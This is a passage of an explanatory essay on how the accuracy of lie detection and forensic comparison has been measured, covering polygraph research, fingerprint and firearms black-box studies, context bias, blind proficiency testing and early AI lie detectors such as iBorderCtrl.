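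The most widely used polygraph method is the comparison-question test. The relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" The comparison questions concern common misdeeds, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" Before the test, the examiner hints that admitting to such misdeeds would look bad, so that most people will deny them and feel uneasy about it. In theory, an innocent person worries more about the comparison questions, and the robber more about the relevant ones. The examiner therefore treats a stronger response to the relevant questions as a sign of deception.

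Innocent people can also find the relevant questions more frightening, because they too know which questions could lead to prison. Verschuere (2024), in *Lie Detection*, considers this the most important criticism of the method, because the method doesn't protect innocent people enough. The National Research Council gives the example of a weapons scientist who may react more strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft, even if the scientist has never spied. People who have been falsely accused before, or who sense that the examiner suspects them, might react in the same way. The polygraph may record their fear accurately, but the examiner then mistakes it for evidence of lying.

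This could make the test less fair to groups that expect suspicion. In 1,141 examinations from government training classes, false positives were significantly more common among truthful African American examinees than truthful white examinees. A separate sample of 375 examinations showed no reliable difference in accuracy, and the National Research Council found too little research to settle the question.

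### Testing for recognition

The concealed-information test avoids part of this problem because the examiner looks for signs of recognition. Suppose a thief took $30 from a drawer and the police have kept the amount secret. The examiner asks whether the sum was $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50. People tend to react to things that are significant to them, so the thief should react most strongly to $30. An innocent suspect may be very frightened, but has no reason to find $30 more frightening than the other amounts.

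This also lets examiners calculate how often an innocent person would fail by chance. If the five options seem equally plausible, the chance of reacting most strongly to the right one is 1 in 5. The chance of doing so on five separate questions is $(1/5)^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. The calculation fails if the details have leaked, or if one option means something to the suspect for another reason. For example, someone who owns an unregistered pistol might react to every question about handguns.

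The test shows at most that a person knows something about the crime, which could also be true of a witness. It also requires a specific event with details known only to the investigators and people with direct knowledge of it. An agency screening its employees for spies usually has no such details, so it has to use comparison questions or something similar.

### What the 2003 review found

The National Research Council's review committee found 194 separate studies of polygraph accuracy. To qualify, a study had to describe its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, include both guilty and innocent people, establish the truth independently of the test, and use scorers who did not know the truth. It also had to report enough data to estimate accuracy and, if it was an experiment, assign participants to groups appropriately. Only 57 studies (about 30%) met these minimum standards and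 had usable data. The committee still considered most of these 57 below the quality that the main US science funders usually require.

All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. The committee measured accuracy with the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

| Type of study | Sets of results | Examinations | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 52 | 3,099 | 0.86 |
| Field (real investigations) | 7 | 582 | 0.89 |

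These figures are AUROCs, not percentages of correct verdicts. A test with an AUROC of 0.9 would correctly classify about 82% of both liars and truthful people if its threshold were set to make the error rates for the two groups equal. Concealed-information tests had a slightly higher median AUROC than comparison-question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant.

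The committee concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can distinguish lying from truth-telling at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" in people who haven't been trained to beat them. At thresholds that wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the tests caught 43% of liars in some studies and all of them in others, and the committee could not explain most of the variation between studies.

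Examiners also differ in how readily they judge a person guilty. In a 1981 study by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, six interpreters rated the same 30 charts on an eight-point scale of confidence in the person's guilt. If they had all used the same cutoff for calling a person deceptive, the false positive rate would have been 27% for the most cautious interpreter and 76% for the least cautious.

There was much less evidence on screening. Four of the 57 studies simulated it by having some participants commit a staged offence and then asking everyone general questions. One was a Defense Department study of the test the Department of Energy used on its staff. The test had an AUROC of 0.90, but the procedure favoured it. When a truthful participant failed, the examiner could look for an innocent explanation, and the researchers then removed some of these people from the results. Nobody looked for such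 explanations when liars failed. The National Research Council found only one study of real screening, involving job applicants at Atlanta's airport. It had an AUROC of 0.81 but did not meet the committee's minimum standards.

### Why confessions inflate accuracy

A field study needs a way to establish who was lying. Researchers often use confessions, but whether a suspect confesses can depend on the polygraph result. Examiners typically press suspects who fail, and some confess. A guilty suspect who passes faces less pressure and may never confess, in which case the study leaves out the polygraph's mistake.

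The National Research Council illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 300 guilty suspects, 200 of whom fail the test, so the test's real sensitivity is 67%. Suppose that 30% of those who fail then confess, compared with 10% of those who pass, and that researchers can include only the cases with a confession.

| | Fail | Pass | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 67% |
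| Suspects who confess | 60 | 10 | 86% |

The researchers would report a sensitivity of 86%. With the same confession rates, even a coin toss would appear to have a sensitivity of 75%. It would fail 150 of the 300 suspects, of whom 45 would confess, and pass the other 150, of whom 15 would confess.

Something similar can happen with innocent suspects. Researchers may learn of a suspect's innocence only when someone else confesses. If an innocent suspect fails the polygraph and the police stop looking for anyone else, that confession may never come, and the false positive never enters the sample. Like hair examiners, polygraph examiners therefore seldom learn of their mistakes. Skeptical Inquirer (2005) reports that a polygraph examiner told Minnesota's legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake".

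Independent scoring of the charts by someone who knows nothing about the case does not solve the problem, because the original result has already influenced which cases researchers can include. An AI lie detector would have the same problem if its developers took their ground truth from people who confessed after the system had flagged them.

In screening, it may not be clear what counts as a correct result. Among the first 2,000 people tested in the Department of Energy's programme, 85 showed significant responses, then admitted minor security lapses, and the department cleared them. Some of the programme's staff counted all 85 as successes. But the programme was supposed to find serious breaches, and by that standard all 85 were false positives, unless some of them were hiding something worse. The National Research Council pointed out that if minor lapses did count, people who passed should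 have faced the same questioning. Officials had said that almost everyone with a security clearance had committed at least one minor lapse, so the polygraph had probably missed many.

### Why mock crimes are too easy

Laboratory studies avoid the confession problem because the researchers decide who is guilty, so they know who is lying. In a typical experiment, some volunteers commit a mock crime and then deny it, while others know nothing about it or only witness it. But the situation is artificial. The volunteers are often students or military trainees, and almost nothing happens to them if they fail the test.

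The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Real criminals have more to fear from detection, which might make their lies easier to spot, but innocent suspects also have more to fear from a mistake, which might produce more false positives. The National Research Council found too little data to choose between these possibilities.

The committee had other reasons to think laboratory studies overestimate accuracy. Experimenters use well-maintained equipment and skilled examiners, and they test people soon after a single, clear event. For similar reasons, medical tests seldom perform as well in general use as in their first evaluations. The laboratory and field figures agree closely, but both probably overstate how well the polygraph works in ordinary investigations.

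Screening is likely to be harder still because the questions have to be vague. A person who is asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised might remember an indiscreet remark to their spouse and be unsure whether it counts. They could feel they were lying while giving an answer the agency would consider true.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even if the polygraph were as accurate in screening as in the better studies, it would still face the base rate problem. The National Research Council imagined an agency that tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an AUROC of 0.90, which it considered better than anyone could expect from real screening, and calculated the results at two thresholds.

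| Threshold | Result | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Set to catch 80% of spies | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Set to limit false positives | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Set to limit false positives | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

At the first threshold, only one in 200 people who fail is a spy, and the agency has to investigate the other 199 or damage their careers. At the second, the agency has only 41 people to investigate, but eight of the ten spies pass. At that threshold, the test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

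A threshold in between does not help much. If the agency sets the test to catch five of the spies, 340 loyal employees also fail.

The problem arises because the scores of liars and truthful people overlap and there are 999 loyal employees for each spy. For spies to make up half of those who fail, a spy would have to be 999 times as likely to fail as a loyal employee. In the table, a spy is five times as likely to fail at the first threshold and about 50 times as likely at the second. A threshold that fails even fewer people would increase this ratio, but it would also let more spies through. Under the committee's simple statistical model, the ratio reaches 999 only when the test misses more than 99% of spies.

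The same test looks far better in a criminal investigation. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, then 4,800 fail at the first threshold, and 4,000 of them (83%) are guilty. The police have already used other evidence to narrow down the suspects, but the agency in the screening example has not been able to. The National Research Council therefore warned against assuming that a polygraph good enough for criminal investigations is also good enough for screening. It concluded that the test was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

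Doctors also screen healthy people for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they generally have either a much more accurate test than the polygraph or a better follow-up test for patients who test positive. A security agency has no follow-up test that can quickly separate eight spies from 1,598 loyal employees.

### The case for using it anyway

Polygraph professionals dispute the low estimates of accuracy. In later meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, they estimate average accuracy at about 89% for tests about a specific event and 85% for screening tests that cover several issues. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), an update of the 2003 review by critics of the method, notes that proponents now claim accuracy of 90% or more.

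Averaging more studies makes an estimate more precise, but it does not remove a bias that the studies share. If many field studies rely on confessions, their average estimate of accuracy will be too high. Verschuere accepts that the polygraph performs better than chance but finds that errors are common, especially false accusations of truthful people.

Suppose, though, the proponents are right that the polygraph correctly classifies 90% of spies and 90% of loyal employees. In the screening example, nine spies would fail, along with 999 loyal employees. More than 99% of the people who failed would still be loyal. The dispute over accuracy matters a great deal for criminal investigations, but much less for spy screening, because neither side's figures would make a failed test good evidence of spying.

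A better defence of screening is that it can be useful even if the charts are unreliable. Someone who expects a polygraph test may decide not to spy, or not to apply for a sensitive job. The National Research Council heard that John Walker, a US Navy officer who spied for the Soviet Union, had been told by his handlers to avoid any post that required a polygraph. The test can also lead people to admit things. The Defense Department reported that most of the significant information from its counterintelligence tests came out in conversation with the examiner, after earlier interviews and investigations had missed it.

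A 1978 experiment supports the effect on admissions. Researchers gave students advance information about a test and later asked whether they had received any. Only 1 of 20 admitted it under ordinary questioning. When the researchers attached another 20 to a fake lie detector, 13 admitted it.

The machine in that experiment detected nothing, so the students' admissions were not evidence that it worked. The same applies to many admissions in real polygraph examinations, particularly those made before the test begins. Any device that people believed in could prompt such admissions. The committee thought deterrence likely but found no direct research on it. Walker's story also complicates the case for deterrence, since he avoided the polygraph and went on spying.

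Deterrence depends on people believing in the test, and the agency's own officials may believe in it too. Issues in Science and Technology reported that many intelligence and law enforcement officials expected polygraph tests to find most of the spies in sensitive positions. The National Research Council found a widespread belief that anyone who passes is cleared of suspicion. In the table, one employee in 1,000 is a spy before the test, compared with about one in 1,245 among those who pass at the stricter threshold. Passing hardly changes the odds, and an agency that relaxes its other precautions because employees have passed could end up less secure.

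Agencies that wanted few false alarms seem to have used something like this stricter threshold. Of 8,784 counterintelligence tests that the Defense Department reported in 2001, only about 3% produced a significant response or substantive information. The committee judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three such tests over 15 years of spying, at least until he had done considerable damage. Spies can also deliberately alter the responses that the polygraph measures, which the committee thought could seriously undermine screening.

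The opposite policy also does harm. A commission on FBI security found that the CIA had at one point accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers involved were in effect suspended, sometimes for years, and morale suffered badly. Deterrence may still justify some testing, but an agency that tests for this reason should take this harm into account and should not treat the results as reliable evidence about individuals.

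### Polygraph testing in 2026

A 1988 law sharply restricts private employers' use of the polygraph, largely because of doubts about screening, and many American courts exclude the results. Federal agencies have kept using the polygraph, and 11 of them were screening employees with it at the time of the 2003 review.

The Defense Department has recently made more use of the polygraph to find people who leak information to the press. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported that investigators had tested about 50 people on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers. *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (CBS News) reported that the leaks concerned weapons stockpiles and that those tested included some of the highest-ranking officials in the military. *What the Pentagon's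 Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* (Schneid, 2026) described the tests as an attempt to find a leaker. The department also wants to develop an AI version of the polygraph, according to *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A leak hunt is a better use of the polygraph than general screening for spies, because investigators can ask about a particular disclosure and may have some reason to suspect the people they test. But the numbers are still unfavourable. Suppose exactly one of the 50 was the source, and the test performed as well as the one in the table at its first threshold. The leaker would have an 80% chance of failing, and about eight innocent people would probably fail too. If the source was not among the 50, everyone who failed would be innocent, and the charts would not reveal this. The National Research Council advised agencies, if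 they use polygraph screening at all, to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against an employee.

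## How error rates were measured for fingerprints and firearms

Polygraph researchers struggle to establish who was lying in real cases. Fingerprint and firearm comparisons are easier to test, because a researcher who takes a print from a volunteer, or fires a gun and keeps the cartridge case, knows where it came from. Yet examiners had compared fingerprints for over a hundred years before anyone tested their accuracy on a large scale.

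A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that its error rate was 1 in 11 million, because the unit had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of only one mistake. PCAST pointed out that this calculation assumes every mistake had been discovered. Mock jurors in an online experiment guessed a rate of about 1 in 5.5 million. When researchers later ran proper tests, they found rates thousands of times higher.

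### What makes a black-box study sound

A black-box study of examiners' errors can be badly designed, so PCAST set six conditions for one that is meant to establish validity:

- It has enough examiners and enough items, and the items resemble those in real cases. An error rate for clean, complete fingerprints says little about smudged partial ones.
- Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the answers.
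- The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance and do not change them after seeing the results.
- People with no stake in the outcome run or oversee the study.
- The researchers release their data and software so that others can check the conclusions.
- Separate groups carry out more than one study and get similar results.

### The fingerprint studies

The prints that police find at crime scenes, called latent prints, are often smudged, distorted or incomplete. An examiner compares a latent print with a clean print from a known person, who may be a suspect or a candidate from a computer search for similar prints. If the latent print is good enough to use, the examiner declares an identification (same finger), an exclusion (different fingers) or an inconclusive result. There is no generally accepted measure of how much similarity an identification requires. A second examiner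 then checks identifications, often knowing what the first one concluded.

Scientists at the FBI and the contractor Noblis ran the first large test, reported in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011). They tested 169 practising examiners, most of them volunteers, with a median of ten years' experience. They assembled 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that resembled the latent prints. Each examiner judged about 100 pairs on a computer and could not return to earlier answers.

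The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.15%. In comparisons of prints from the same finger, they wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time. Of the 169 examiners, 85% did this at least once, although 65% of participants had said they were unaware of ever having done so since their training.

PCAST gives the study's sensitivity as 92.5%, but that share of same-finger comparisons includes inconclusive answers as well as identifications. The paper's other figures imply that examiners identified the right finger in only about 61% of all same-finger comparisons.

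PCAST also recalculated the false positive rate more cautiously than Ulery and colleagues had. It excluded the 455 inconclusive answers on different-finger pairs, leaving six errors in 3,628 conclusive answers, or 1 in 604. Because six errors is a small number, it then reported the upper 95% confidence limit, 1 in 306.

The same method gave a much worse figure for a 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police laboratory. Examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive answers, or 1 in 24, with an upper limit of 1 in 18. The pairs of prints from different fingers should have been easier to tell apart, because the laboratory had not chosen them for their similarity. Its researchers thought 35 of the 42 errors were probably clerical, such as marking the wrong box, but could not be certain. Without those 35, the upper limit would be 1 in 73. PCAST kept them in because researchers should not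 remove errors after seeing the results. This also seems right because a clerical error in a real case can incriminate an innocent person.

PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison is foundationally valid, but that jurors should hear both limits, 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. It also noted that the FBI study lacked independent oversight.

Databases have grown since 2011, and a larger database is more likely to contain a stranger's print that closely resembles the latent one. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested this with known prints from searches of the FBI's current system. The 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses.

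| Response | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print not usable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The false identification rate was still about 0.2%, so the researchers found no sign that the larger database had increased it. One participant made most of the false identifications, so the reported rate would have been much lower without this person and much higher with two or three similar participants. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, note that the researchers published their response data, as PCAST had recommended, and that some participants did not finish. About 9% of the assigned comparisons have no response.

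Examiners in both studies worked without the second check that laboratories use. No two examiners in the 2011 study made the same false identification, although an average of 23 people judged each pair. A second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would therefore probably have caught all six false identifications. The Justice Department suggested to PCAST that multiplying the two examiners' error rates would give the rate after such a check. PCAST objected that both examiners may err on a difficult pair. The data on wrong exclusions support PCAST. If examiners' mistakes were unrelated, two examiners would both wrongly exclude about 0.56% of same-finger pairs, but Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85%. A second check still removes most errors, but fewer than multiplying the rates would predict.

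### Firearms tests in which the right answer was always present

A gun leaves scratches and dents on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. Guns of the same model share some of these marks by design, so an examiner looks for finer ones that come from manufacture and wear. Under the rules of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the examiner may declare an identification if the marks are in "sufficient agreement". PCAST called this definition circular, because agreement counts as sufficient when the examiner is convinced that the marks are extremely unlikely to have come from different guns.

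Firearms examiners had tested themselves before 2014, with nearly perfect results. But four of the studies that PCAST reviewed used a closed set, in which examiners matched bullets or cartridge cases from three to ten guns with samples known to come from those same guns. Because the right gun was always among the options, examiners only had to pick the closest match, as was usually the case in the 2001 bite-mark study. In a real investigation, the police may not have found the right gun.

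Each answer in a closed-set test also helps the examiner work out the others. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a US military laboratory, compared such tests to a Sudoku puzzle. His centre paid for a better study at the Ames Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory with no ties to law enforcement. PCAST compared the different designs' results for items that did not come from the known gun.

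| Design | Inconclusive answers | False matches among conclusive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closed set (four studies) | 0.2% | 1 in 5,103 |
| Partly open set (Miami-Dade) | 41.8% | 1 in 48 |
| Independent comparisons (Ames) | 33.7% | 1 in 66 |

A committee of firearms specialists replied that sorting a set of items is realistic, because examiners often begin a case by sorting the ammunition from a crime scene. But as PCAST answered, the testimony that matters in court links ammunition to one particular gun, and closed sets do not measure how often examiners get that link wrong. A lie detector's task is similarly easier when it only has to pick which of two statements is the lie.

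*A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) describes the Ames study, which used 25 new Ruger pistols of the same model. Each examiner received 15 problems, each with one questioned cartridge case and three from a known gun. In five of the problems all four cases came from the same gun, and in the other ten the questioned case came from a different gun. The examiners did not know how many problems were of each kind, and no gun appeared in more than one of an examiner's problems. The 218 examiners who returned their answers left two comparisons blank in total.

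| Examiner's answer | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,075 | 22 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 |
| Elimination | 4 | 1,421 |
| Total | 1,090 | 2,178 |

PCAST reports the same counts for the different-gun comparisons. It found the study well designed but concluded that firearms comparison fell short of foundational validity because there was only one such study.

### Three error rates from the same answers

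The error rate for the different-gun comparisons depends on what happens to the 735 inconclusive answers.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not errors, but included in the total | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out altogether | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 757 ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% |

Baldwin and colleagues chose the 1.0% figure, which includes inconclusive answers in its total. AFTE's guidelines tell examiners to answer "inconclusive" when the marks are not clear enough to decide. Guns do sometimes leave poor marks, and the examiners judged 2.3% of the known cartridge cases unsuitable for comparison. An inconclusive answer also does not link an innocent person's gun to a crime. The 1.0% is the figure to use for calculating a positive predictive value, as long as sensitivity also includes inconclusive answers in its total.

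PCAST preferred the 1.5% figure, following its usual rule, because the evidence against a defendant is normally a conclusive result. The choice could make a large difference because examiners vary in how often they reach a conclusion. In the 2011 fingerprint study, individual examiners reached a conclusion on anywhere from 7% to 96% of different-finger pairs. An examiner near the bottom of that range could have a low error rate across all comparisons just because they seldom reached a conclusion.

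The argument for the 34.8% figure is that the cartridge cases came from different guns, and in 757 answers the examiners failed to say so. An inconclusive result does not clear an innocent gun owner. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) calls it problematic to count inconclusive answers as correct, and cites the statisticians Dorfman and Valliant, among others, on the same point. It also reports that a major provider of proficiency tests counted inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998, and seems to have stopped partly because of high error rates in ballistics.

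Examiners answered "inconclusive" in 34% of comparisons when the guns were different, but in only 1% when the guns were the same. Poor-quality marks cannot explain most of the 735 inconclusive answers, because they would have left examiners unsure about as often in both cases. Laboratory policy probably explains much of the gap. Forty-five examiners answered "inconclusive" to all ten different-gun comparisons, while 96 never did. Some participants told the researchers that they could not eliminate a gun when every cartridge case came from the same model. The 34.8% therefore partly reflects rules about what examiners may say, and it would be wrong to present it to a jury as the rate of false matches.

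But examiners in this study answered "inconclusive" about 33 times as often when the guns were different as when they were the same. The answer was therefore considerable evidence that the guns were different, and the usual reading of it as neutral is also wrong here. Such evidence would matter a great deal to a defendant.

No single rate conveys all of this, so it seems best to publish the full table of answers. The same applies to an AI judge that can answer "uncertain". Without the full table, its developers could reduce its false accusations by having it answer "uncertain" on difficult statements, and readers would not know how many honest speakers it had failed to clear.

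### Who took part and who dropped out

Statisticians have since criticised the studies that PCAST accepted as well as those it rejected. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 firearms studies and concluded that all had flaws serious enough to invalidate them as evidence for the field. In their view, the error rates of firearms examiners "remain unknown". Pooling the results would not help, because the studies share the same flaws.

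One problem is how participants were selected. According to Khan and Carriquiry, every black-box study to date has relied on volunteers, who may be better at the task than examiners who do not volunteer. The FBI and the Ames Laboratory narrowed the group further in a later study, accepting only AFTE members who worked in accredited public laboratories in the United States. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts in a legal database and found that only 38% both belonged to AFTE and worked for a public employer. Those 60 experts were not a representative sample either, but the result suggests that the study left out many of the people who testify.

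Missing answers could matter even more. Baldwin and colleagues sent materials to 284 people and heard back from 218, so almost a quarter dropped out. Their absence would do little harm if they were no different from the rest, but Khan and Carriquiry found in data from other black-box studies that the examiners who made a disproportionate share of the errors also left more items unanswered.

A few examiners can change the measured error rate considerably. In the Ames study, five examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. If five of the 66 examiners who dropped out had been equally error-prone, and the other 61 had made no false matches, the study would have recorded 42 false matches in 2,838 answers, and the rate would have been 1.5% instead of 1.0%. Nobody knows how many false matches the examiners who dropped out would have made.

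The choice of items can also make a test too easy or too narrow. Baldwin and colleagues report that in some earlier studies, an examiner removed poorly marked samples before the test began. They did not do this, but they used only one model of pistol, a Ruger, and one brand of ammunition. They chose the Ruger partly because it cost up to 30% less than a comparable Glock, and partly because nobody had suggested that its marks were unusually easy or hard to compare. These reasons are sensible, but they don't show that the results apply to other guns used in crimes. Cuellar and colleagues want researchers to establish which guns and ammunition criminals use, and then sample from those.

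Examiners in all these studies also knew that someone would check their answers. This may have made them more careful than usual, or more willing to answer "inconclusive". But they may instead have been less careful, or less willing to answer "inconclusive", because a mistake in a study couldn't send anyone to prison.

### How the FBI and examiners defend the studies

The FBI Laboratory has told a court that the firearms studies show examiners "enjoy a very low false positive rate". The best support is the later study with the Ames Laboratory, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. The estimated false positive rate was 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and about 80% of the examiners made no errors of either kind.

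The researchers argue that their test was harder than ordinary work. They used steel ammunition and guns likely to share marks from the manufacturing process, and some of the samples compared were up to 850 firings apart. Examiners could not fire the gun again for more samples or ask a colleague to check their conclusion. Baldwin and colleagues similarly stressed that they had measured individual examiners, not laboratories, whose checks might catch many of the errors.

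These are fair answers to the complaint about easy items, and they suggest that error rates could be lower in casework than in the studies. They don't address the use of volunteers or the missing answers, which probably made error rates in the studies lower than in casework. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. PCAST wanted a second study from a separate group, and it is debatable whether the later study qualifies, because the Ames Laboratory was involved in both.

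Ulery and colleagues defended their fingerprint study on more practical grounds. No list of all American fingerprint examiners exists, so nobody could draw a random sample of them. The team considered a representative sample impracticable and described their rates as useful reference estimates that would not apply in every situation. This is a much more modest claim than the FBI made in court about firearms.

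The Ames study does not establish an error rate for the whole field, but it shows that qualified examiners make false matches, that a few examiners make most of them, and that the closed-set results were far too optimistic. Courts can use these findings without treating 1 in 66 as the error rate of whichever examiner is testifying. Chin, Growns and colleagues note in *Towards cumulative forensic science* that the paper by Cuellar and colleagues can be read as leaving some flawed studies with no use beyond planning, which would be too harsh.

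### Brandon Mayfield and the effect of context

After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, an FBI examiner compared a latent print from the case with the prints of Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. The examiner declared a match with "100 percent certainty". Spanish authorities could not confirm it, and the match was wrong.

Reviewers thought the error came partly from reasoning backwards. The examiner had originally marked seven points in the latent print, but reinterpreted five of them after seeing Mayfield's print, to fit it better. Mayfield's print then led the FBI's examiners to find further features in the latent print that were not there.

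In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror, the fingerprint examiner David Charlton and a colleague used the case in an experiment. They gave five examiners pairs of prints that they had declared matches in real cases five years earlier. The researchers led the examiners to believe the prints were from the Mayfield error, but told them to ignore that. Four of the five no longer declared a match.

Some examiners would have changed their minds without a misleading story. When Ulery and colleagues retested 75 of their participants after about seven months, 10–15% of the conclusive answers changed. Four of the five examiners who were given a misleading story changed their answers, which is a much higher rate, but five people are too few for a good estimate of the effect. A small 2009 study did not find harm. Examiners who received biasing information made no false identifications in 69 conclusive answers,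 while those who did not made one in 43. The evidence shows that context can sway an expert, but not how often this happens in casework.

Evidence of backward reasoning is stronger. In more than 90% of the identifications in a 2015 study by FBI scientists, examiners changed the features they had marked in the latent print after seeing the known one. Some of these changes may be harmless, because a clear print can help an examiner notice a real detail in a smudged one. But the study's only false identification rested almost entirely on features the examiner had added or deleted at this stage.

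One remedy is to show examiners the information in stages. The examiner marks the features of the latent print and records whether it is good enough to use before seeing the known print. Any later change must be documented separately, so a reviewer can tell which features the examiner found independently. The FBI adopted rules of this kind after the Mayfield error, and PCAST wanted every laboratory to do the same.

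Some information should never reach the examiner, such as whether the suspect has confessed, even though a confession is relevant to whether the suspect left the print. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* gives two reasons. The first is that examiners usually hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, and weighing the whole case is not the examiner's job. The second is that the same evidence may be counted twice. If an examiner declares a match partly because the suspect confessed, the jury will treat the confession and the fingerprint as independent evidence when they are not.

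In the 2011 study, four of the five latent prints that led to false identifications came from galvanised metal, where the ridges often appeared light instead of dark. An examiner probably needs to know what the surface was to interpret such a print properly.

### Slipping test items into ordinary casework

Laboratories can also use blind proficiency testing, in which they disguise items with known answers as ordinary cases so that examiners do not know they are being tested. CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, describes a programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center. Over two years, the laboratory's quality staff inserted 376 prints into 144 test cases. Examiners decided whether each print was good enough for a database search, ran the search and reported whether any candidate looked similar enough to associate with the print. A separate team judged their answers.

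This method avoids several weaknesses of the black-box studies. Examiners don't know which cases are tests, so they have no reason to behave differently than they do in casework. The laboratory does not need volunteers, and examiners cannot quietly drop out of a test that looks like assigned work. The test also covers the laboratory's normal procedures, including the information examiners usually receive about a case.

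The test items still have to be realistic. Researchers ran the Houston prints through software that scores print quality from 0 to 100 and sorted them into three groups, called good, bad and ugly. CSAFE reports that over 92% of the prints were good enough for a database search. A laboratory could use such scores to check that its test prints are as difficult as those in its real cases, and to report error rates separately for clear and poor prints.

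Ulery and colleagues agreed that participants in an ideal study would not recognise it as a test, but they doubted this was practical. Many laboratories handle physical evidence and must document everyone who has held it, which makes a fake case hard to disguise. The researchers thought such a study would be easier where all the work is electronic, as it is for an AI judge.

Blind testing is also slow when errors are rare. Even if all 376 Houston prints had been independent tests for false identifications and examiners had made none, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.8%. A single laboratory would need many years of such tests to confirm a rate as low as the FBI study's. Several laboratories using the same procedures could confirm it sooner by pooling their results.

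## AI systems that judge whether people are lying

The best test of firearms examiners came from an outside laboratory and covered thousands of comparisons. Developers of AI lie detectors have mostly tested their own systems, sometimes on a few dozen people. These systems are based on the polygraph's premise that lying changes something observable, but they look for the change in a person's face, voice, eyes or words. Most need no sensors on the body, so a government could use them on people it could not polygraph, such as everyone who crosses a border.

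### iBorderCtrl and the reading of faces

The EU put €4.5 million into iBorderCtrl, a research project meant to speed up checks on travellers from outside the EU at its land borders. Before the trip, a traveller would answer questions from a computer-generated border guard on camera. Software called Silent Talker would then score the answers for signs of deception.

*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. Neural networks find the head and eyes in each frame of video, and other networks record their state, such as whether the left eye is closed or half closed. The software summarises how 38 such features change over a short period and passes the summary to a final network, which gives a score between −1 and +1. The software treats scores too close to the dividing line as unclassifiable.

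The final network learned from examples which combinations of movements went with deceptive answers. O'Shea told MIT Technology Review (*Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse*, 2020) that the team had no working model of the process and did not need one. The psychologist Ewout Meijer objected that even if software could read facial movements better than any human, that would not establish that those movements reveal lying. A 2003 review of 158 supposed cues to deception found most of them unreliable. The developers accept that no single cue works but argue that combinations do. A good test on people known to be lying or telling the truth could show whether they are right, even without a theory of why combinations would work.

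The system's developers ran the accuracy study, and O'Shea and Crockett also helped set up a company to sell the software. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) reports 32 participants, although the abstract of the developers' paper gives 30. Truthful participants kept their own identities and packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items. Deceptive participants received a false identity and a short life history, and hid a fake drug package made of soap powder in the suitcase. The avatar asked each person 13 questions. On people who were not in its training data, the system's accuracy was 73.66% for deception and 75.55% for truthfulness.

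The two decimal places overstate the result's precision. The researchers cut the interviews into 86,586 segments, but segments from the same person resemble each other, so the effective sample size is much closer to 32. If the system had been right about 24 of 32 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 89%. The deceptive participants were also reciting an identity they had just learned. The software may have detected the effort of remembering it, which a smuggler travelling on a real passport would not show.

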